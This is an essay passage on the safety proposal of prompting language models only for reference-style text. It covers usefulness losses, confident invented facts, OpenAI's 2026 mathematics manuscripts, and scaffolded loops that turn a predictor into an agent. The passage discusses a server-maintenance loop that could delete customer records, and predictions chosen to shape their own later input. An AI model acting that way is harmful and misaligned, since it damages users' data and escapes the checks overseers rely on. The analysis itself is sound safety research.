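The table sorts common uses by what a reference-style text can offer. The groupings are judgements about the genre, and skilled prompting could change a few of them.

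| Use | Text to prompt for | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | Encyclopedia entry | Anything very recent or local |
| Explanation | Textbook section | Follow-up questions |
| Tutoring | Chapter on common mistakes | Someone who chooses the next exercise |
| Personal advice | Entry on the problem in general | Attention to the user's own case |
| Persuasive writing | Nothing suitable | All of it |
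| Coding | Programming textbook | Changes to large existing programs, and testing |
| Tool use | Description of the procedure | The action itself |
| Surveying research | Review article | A search for the latest papers |
| New research | Journal article or future textbook | Possibly everything that is new |

Explanation loses the least usefulness under the restriction. Users can even set the level through the heading, since "Tides, for readers aged ten to twelve" and "Tidal dynamics" lead to very different accounts of the Moon's pull. But users have to turn every follow-up question into another heading, which they wouldn't have to do with an assistant.

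With prompts restricted this way, a model can do only part of a tutor's job. A prompt that begins "Pupils who write 52 − 38 = 26 have usually" reads like a handbook for teachers, and a good model will continue it with the right diagnosis, that they subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. But a tutor can also notice that a pupil is bored, or pick the next sum so that she sees for herself why her method fails, and a handbook can't do either. A tutor does these things to change what the pupil can do, so a model that predicts a good tutor is predicting someone goal-directed.

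Programming textbooks contain a lot of code, so a prompt in that style will produce a function that sorts dates or reads a spreadsheet. But most programming consists of changing existing software. A prompt for that would have to contain the relevant files and a description of the problem, which would make it resemble the working notes of a programmer with a job to finish. A textbook-style prompt also produces only the code, so a person still has to run it, read any error messages and try again. A coding agent, which is a model in a scaffold that edits files and runs tests, does all of this itself.

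The largest projects of 2026 depend heavily on this sort of repeated action, which is very different from a single continuation of a textbook chapter. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that the effort used a large swarm of AI agents.

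How much these losses matter depends on who adopts the restriction. A company that sells an assistant would lose most of its product. The commenter with the 2067 textbook had in mind a small team in a closed room. That team could probably accept the losses in every row of the table except the last, because it wants the model for new research.

### What nobody has written yet

Medical textbooks contain no cure for Alzheimer's disease, so if someone prompts a model for the Alzheimer's chapter of one, an accurate prediction won't contain a cure either. It will describe the plaques in the brain, the drugs that slow the decline a little, and the trials that failed. A better predictor would leave out a cure more reliably, even if it could work one out.

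Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a competitiveness problem. If a model only predicts texts that could exist now, users can only get from it what somebody could plausibly produce now, even if the model is capable of more.

The "ARC Technical Report" label, which led GPT-3.5 to produce text promising a full solution to the alignment problem, is a small example. The promised report would review the state of the problem, set out principles and strategies for designing AI systems, and discuss the implications. Almost any report on the subject could follow the same plan. The label made the text more confident, but there is no sign that it made it better informed. Hubinger and colleagues point out that they had obtained a prediction of an article claiming to solve alignment, and couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt at solving it.

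A user could ask for a book from the future instead. But all the training data come from the past, including many texts written as if they came from the future. One forum commenter illustrates the difficulty with the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory". There are no prompt factories, so a page with that title on today's web would be fiction, and a model that predicts well will write fiction. The commenter also contrasts asking for a proof that there are infinitely many primes with asking for blueprints for a working fusion power plant. Many people have written out the proof and hardly anyone fakes it, so a model will probably give a real one. Blueprints for a working fusion plant are wrong or invented wherever they appear, so a model that responded with a working design would be predicting the web badly.

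The form of a reference work doesn't help, because people parody that too. Another commenter was sure that someone on the forum LessWrong had written a post as if from the future. The first search result led to a writing game called Wikipedia Articles from the Future.

Hubinger and colleagues have a closely related worry about parody textbooks. When a model predicts a text written in the present but given a later date, they think it is very likely to be fiction. Their best guess was that the models of the time mostly predicted such texts. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when they explicitly told it otherwise. An earlier draft of their paper used a future date, instead of the ARC label, to get a better attempt at the alignment solution. They removed the example after further tests because the effect wasn't clearly real.

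One proposal is to train a model on texts in the order in which people wrote them, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. Most of the gaps between the earlier and later text would be short, however, and a model that has learned to predict a week ahead may not be able to predict forty years ahead. If it can, it may also predict the AIs of that future, including malign ones.

### Predicting results that nobody has

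The limit discussed so far is on what the text would contain, and the model may have learned much more than that. Yudkowsky's list of primes showed that training can reward abilities that the people who wrote the training text never needed. The difficulty is finding a prompt that brings out those abilities.

An early forum post on systems trained by prediction imagines a journal article with the sentence "We looked at the treated cell in the microscope and it appeared to be", followed by a blank. Biology determines what the cell looked like, whatever the researchers expected to see. Training therefore keeps rewarding a better understanding of cells, even after the model understands them better than any biologist. A user could then write the same sentence about an experiment nobody has done to have the model predict the result.

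Asking the model for a results section is the best reply to the objection about Alzheimer's disease. A results section passes the tests for non-agentic text about as easily as a table of constants does. It is also better to ask for than a textbook chapter, because it is supposed to report what happened rather than what its author believes.

Journals don't publish a fair sample of trial results. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of new treatments work, and that researchers publish every success but only one failure in five. Out of 100 trials, readers see 5 successes and 19 failures. A model that has learned this pattern perfectly will give an untried treatment a 21 percent chance of success when the prompt looks like a published paper, although the real chance is 5 percent. The user would have to correct for this publication bias, and the size of the correction varies by field.

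A commenter on the post broadened this objection, arguing that if people's writing on a subject is untrustworthy, a model that learns to predict it learns to be untrustworthy on that subject too. The post's author suggested putting a special mark on the fifty clearest and most insightful journal articles ever written, then using it in prompts as a provenance tag for quality. This might well get writing as good as the best people have managed, but the articles wouldn't teach the model that the mark stands for anything better than that.

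The commenter also doubted that a model could produce a cure for Alzheimer's in one step. Finding one probably takes a long series of logical steps that each narrow the possibilities, so a model that finds a cure must be searching for it. A search can turn up a strange solution that fits the wording of the request but does something terrible. The author replied that search is not dangerous in itself, since programs search through text all the time. That is true of search in general, but the worry about strange solutions remains. Prompting for ordinary text is appealing partly because the text carries people's usual assumptions, and the further a search goes, the less likely it is to stay within them.

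### The mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large body of apparently new knowledge as ordinary research papers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave an internal model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions an earlier AI-generated result, a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture that the company shared in May.

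A mathematical proof consists of definitions and deductions about things without goals, so the manuscripts show that very impersonal text can contain results that are new to its readers. If even half of the manuscripts are correct, it is no longer reasonable to say that language models can only repeat what people have written.

It is much less clear that a predictor could have produced them. OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal model, presumably this one, resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training. The best clue comes from the model that OpenAI researchers used to reach gold-medal level on mathematical olympiad problems in 2025. The Decoder's *openai claims a breakthrough in llm reasoning on complex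 math problems* quotes one of them, Wei, who credits "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computing power at the time of answering. His colleague Hsu told Scientific American that they had extended the thinking time from minutes to hours, with surprising gains.

If the 2026 model had similar training, it learned partly from rewards for good answers. It would then produce steps because they lead to a proof, whereas a base model produces steps because they are likely to come next. The Indian Express also reports that a single AI agent produced nearly every result from a single prompt. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, so nobody outside the company can check whether they resembled the opening of a paper or an instruction to solve a problem. Giving a base model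 the titles and opening definitions of the same papers would be a fair test of the restriction, but nobody appears to have done it.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject, with two advantages that a book on AI alignment lacks. A model can learn from many correct proofs, and a computer can check new ones written in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

Much of the work still needs checking. By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or fixable, and worries mainly about the proofs with no Lean version. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked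 at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, and only one had a formal check.

OpenAI has also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Outsiders cannot assess the claim yet.

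### Errors in an encyclopedic voice

Encyclopedia entries on villages usually give a population, and very rarely state that the writer doesn't know it. If the figure wasn't in the model's training data, the likeliest continuation of such an entry therefore still contains a number. The model generates one that is plausible for a village of that kind, perhaps 1,340, and words it like an established fact. An assistant can reply that it isn't sure, but the conventions of a reference work leave little room for that, so the restriction removes one of the few warnings a reader might get.

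One invented fact can lead to others. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts the next words from text stating that Maxwell wrote the paper. People who write such sentences have usually looked the name up, so the model treats its own guess as good evidence and builds on it. Similarly, a model that begins an entry with an invented founding date may go on to invent a founder and a dispute over the land that fit the date.

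Meta ran into the problem of false authority in November 2022, when it released a model called Galactica. The model's training data, about 106 billion tokens, came mostly from scientific papers, with some textbooks, encyclopedias and other reference material. Visitors to its website could ask for a literature review or an encyclopedia article on any subject. Galactica did well on tests for its time. When Meta's researchers asked for equations, it got 68.2 percent right, compared with 49.0 percent for GPT-3. But users soon got it to write a serious-sounding article on the history of bears in space, and it invented papers and credited them to real scientists. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it on subjects he knew and complained that its answers were wrong or biased but sounded right. Meta took the public demonstration down after three days.

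The language model Galactica went further than the restriction, because its training data as well as its prompts consisted mainly of scholarly and reference text. This made it better at science but did not stop it from inventing sources. If anything, the invented sources were harder to spot because it wrote fluently in the style of a scientific paper.

In 2023, Microsoft researchers tried a more deliberate version of the same idea with a series of small models called phi. They trained the first, phi-1, on about 7 billion tokens of code and explanation. Some of this was web text they had filtered for educational value, and the rest was textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. With only 1.3 billion parameters, phi-1 solved about half the problems in a standard test of writing short programs, a score that much larger models of the time struggled to match. So models can learn skills efficiently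 from textbook-like data. The next model, phi-1.5, learned largely from artificial textbooks on general knowledge. The researchers reported that it produced less toxic text than models trained on the web, but it still made things up.

Those models are old, and current ones make fewer crude mistakes. The mathematics manuscripts give a more recent measure, though for a different sort of text. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) covers the first corrections. As Mint explains, a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations across 14 others. Within a few days, it had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent. The true error rate is probably higher, because few people can have read most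 of the manuscripts in that time, although some of the revisions were minor.

Even a formal proof can lead readers to trust an argument it doesn't verify. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes paper with a Lean proof, but according to Hindustan Times, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the proof doesn't correspond to what the paper says. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but in a different way. If he is right, the computer has checked an argument that most readers will never see, and the argument in the paper has not been formally checked.

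An easy but partial remedy for the village example is to generate ten versions of the entry and compare the populations. If they range from 400 to 9,000, the figures are guesses. This works for isolated guesses, but it can't detect a mistake so common in the training data that the model makes it every time. The user also has to read all ten versions for disagreements instead of choosing the one that sounds best.

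### Putting the text to work

People who lose a useful function usually try to rebuild it. Suppose a company's web server keeps running out of disk space, and the company's only language model is one that continues reference works. An engineer writes a short program that works as follows.

1. It gives the model the opening of a handbook on server maintenance, with the sentence "In one typical case, the disk report reads as follows", and pastes in the server's real report.
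2. The model continues that administrators in this situation usually delete log files more than thirty days old, and it gives the command for doing so.
3. The program picks out the command and runs it on the server.
4. It pastes in the new disk report and asks the model for the next paragraph.
5. It repeats these steps until a fifth of the disk is free.

Every paragraph describes what administrators usually do, so a check of form and stance would find nothing wrong. But the server, the program and the model together work toward freeing a fifth of the disk. The stopping rule sets that goal, and the model supplies ways to reach it. This can do serious harm even with no schemer in the text. Suppose a paragraph mentions that some administrators save space by moving the customer database elsewhere. If the command deletes the original before the copy is complete, the company loses its customer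 records.

The loop also makes the prompt look less like a handbook over time. No published handbook contains forty disk reports taken a minute apart, each showing the effect of the previous paragraph. As the reports accumulate, the most likely source of the text shifts from a handbook to an AI agent's log, and the model starts to predict what an agent would do next. Hubinger and colleagues raise a related problem. If a model assigns very high probability to the text being its own output, almost anything it writes is a correct prediction, so it is very hard to guarantee anything about what it will write. They expect developers to deal with this anyway, because such a model would be useless.

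### Predictions that shape their own sequel

A forum post from the time of GPT-2 describes another danger in such loops, one that doesn't depend on what the text is about. A team asks a model to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", then gives it journal articles about whichever material it names so that it can answer more detailed questions. Suppose the articles on pyrite are odd and hard to predict, while those on hematite are clear. A model that picks the answer that makes the sentence and the articles most coherent as a whole may answer "hematite" because of the articles that would follow. It would then be choosing its answer partly for the effect on its later input, which is what a goal-directed system does.

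A commenter objected that a model with consistent probabilities wouldn't favor an answer just because the article that follows is easier to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives pyrite a probability of 60 percent and hematite 40 percent. The most predictable article has a probability of 1 in 1,000 given pyrite and 1 in 10 given hematite. Software that searches for the single most likely combination of answer and article would pick hematite, because 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 is greater than 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006. Ordinary sampling would still produce "pyrite" 60 percent of the time. The probabilities of all the possible pyrite articles add up to one, so the low probability of each article doesn't make the answer less likely.

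The post accepted this as a point of logic but said that a real system might still get it wrong. When a system learns that A leads to B, and it had considered B unlikely, it can either raise its estimate of B's probability or lower its estimate of A's. People often choose wrongly between the two, and a system that relies on rules of thumb might too.

The commenter also argued that ordinary training doesn't encourage manipulative answers. It makes the word that actually came next more likely, and it doesn't reward a bad guess for making later words easier to predict. The author replied that manipulative answers could still appear as a side effect of the useful habit of working out which long stretch of text the next word belongs to.

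For a base model that samples one token at a time, the commenter seems to have the stronger argument. The opposing argument has more force when a scaffold generates many complete continuations and keeps the one with the highest score, because it then selects among whole sequences, much like the software that chose hematite. Restricting prompts to reference works does not change that selection.

The post suggests several precautions, such as fixing the training data in advance or clearing the model's memory between an answer and any new text that depends on it. Clearing the memory should work when the team builds the loop on purpose. But the team fed the articles back so that the model would connect them with its answer, and clearing the memory removes some of that benefit.

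### Why predictors make poor agents

A scaffold can turn a predictor into an agent, but often not a very good one. Douglas and colleagues describe two reasons that would apply even to a perfect predictor.

The first is the problem with Maxwell, which they call an auto-suggestive delusion. Their main example is an expert trader with private information, who buys when a stock is about to rise and sells when it is about to fall, and so always makes a profit. A model that sees only the trades learns, correctly, that a profit follows every trade. When it trades by itself, it buys or sells at random and expects a profit each time.

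The engineer's handbook has the same weakness. In a real case history, the sentence "The technician restarted the database" is evidence that the database had frozen, because the technician checked it before acting. When the model writes the sentence and the program carries it out, nobody has checked the database, but the model continues as if someone had.

The other problem is predictor-policy incoherence, which a small card game illustrates. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever comes later. Any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

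Suppose a model has learned from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they have to pick two more diamonds by luck. Those who start with a heart win half the time. Among the winners, therefore, hearts are twice as common as diamonds on the first turn:

$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

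When asked to play as a winner would, the model starts with a heart two times out of three. But if it started with a diamond, it would always play the other two cards correctly, because every winner who started with a diamond did. It chooses its first card as though a much worse player were going to play the other two.

Douglas and colleagues prove that developers can remove this problem by repeatedly letting the model play and retraining it on the games it wins. The following figures come from working through the card game by hand.

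| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model asked to play as a winner | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

They also tested both problems with small networks. In one game, the player has to set fifteen switches to match a secret code, and the code for the last five changes every time. The network learned from experts who had the code, so it predicted that its own guesses would be right as well. Training it on its own attempts, with the failures labeled, cut their measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, because it still had to guess the last five switches.

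The other test was noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) against an opponent who moved at random, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A network trained on all 255,168 possible games, and asked to play as a winner, scored 0.71 on average when it went first. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, it scored 0.83. Its score when going second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it went first in every game used for retraining.

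These are toy games, and nobody has shown that the same repair accounts for much of the improvement in large language models, though Douglas and colleagues note that common post-training methods also train models on their own outputs. The result is still a concern for anyone relying on the restriction. Suppose the engineer's program keeps making mistakes because the model assumes that somebody has looked at the server. The engineer would naturally record what happened after each command, keep the runs that freed disk space, and train the model on them. After enough rounds, the model picks commands because they free disk space, so a series of sensible steps has turned the engineer's handbook into an agent.

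Douglas and colleagues also suggest the opposite, leaving such flaws in place or even building them in, so that a powerful model stays bad at certain kinds of action. In the noughts and crosses test, that would mean accepting the score of 0.71.
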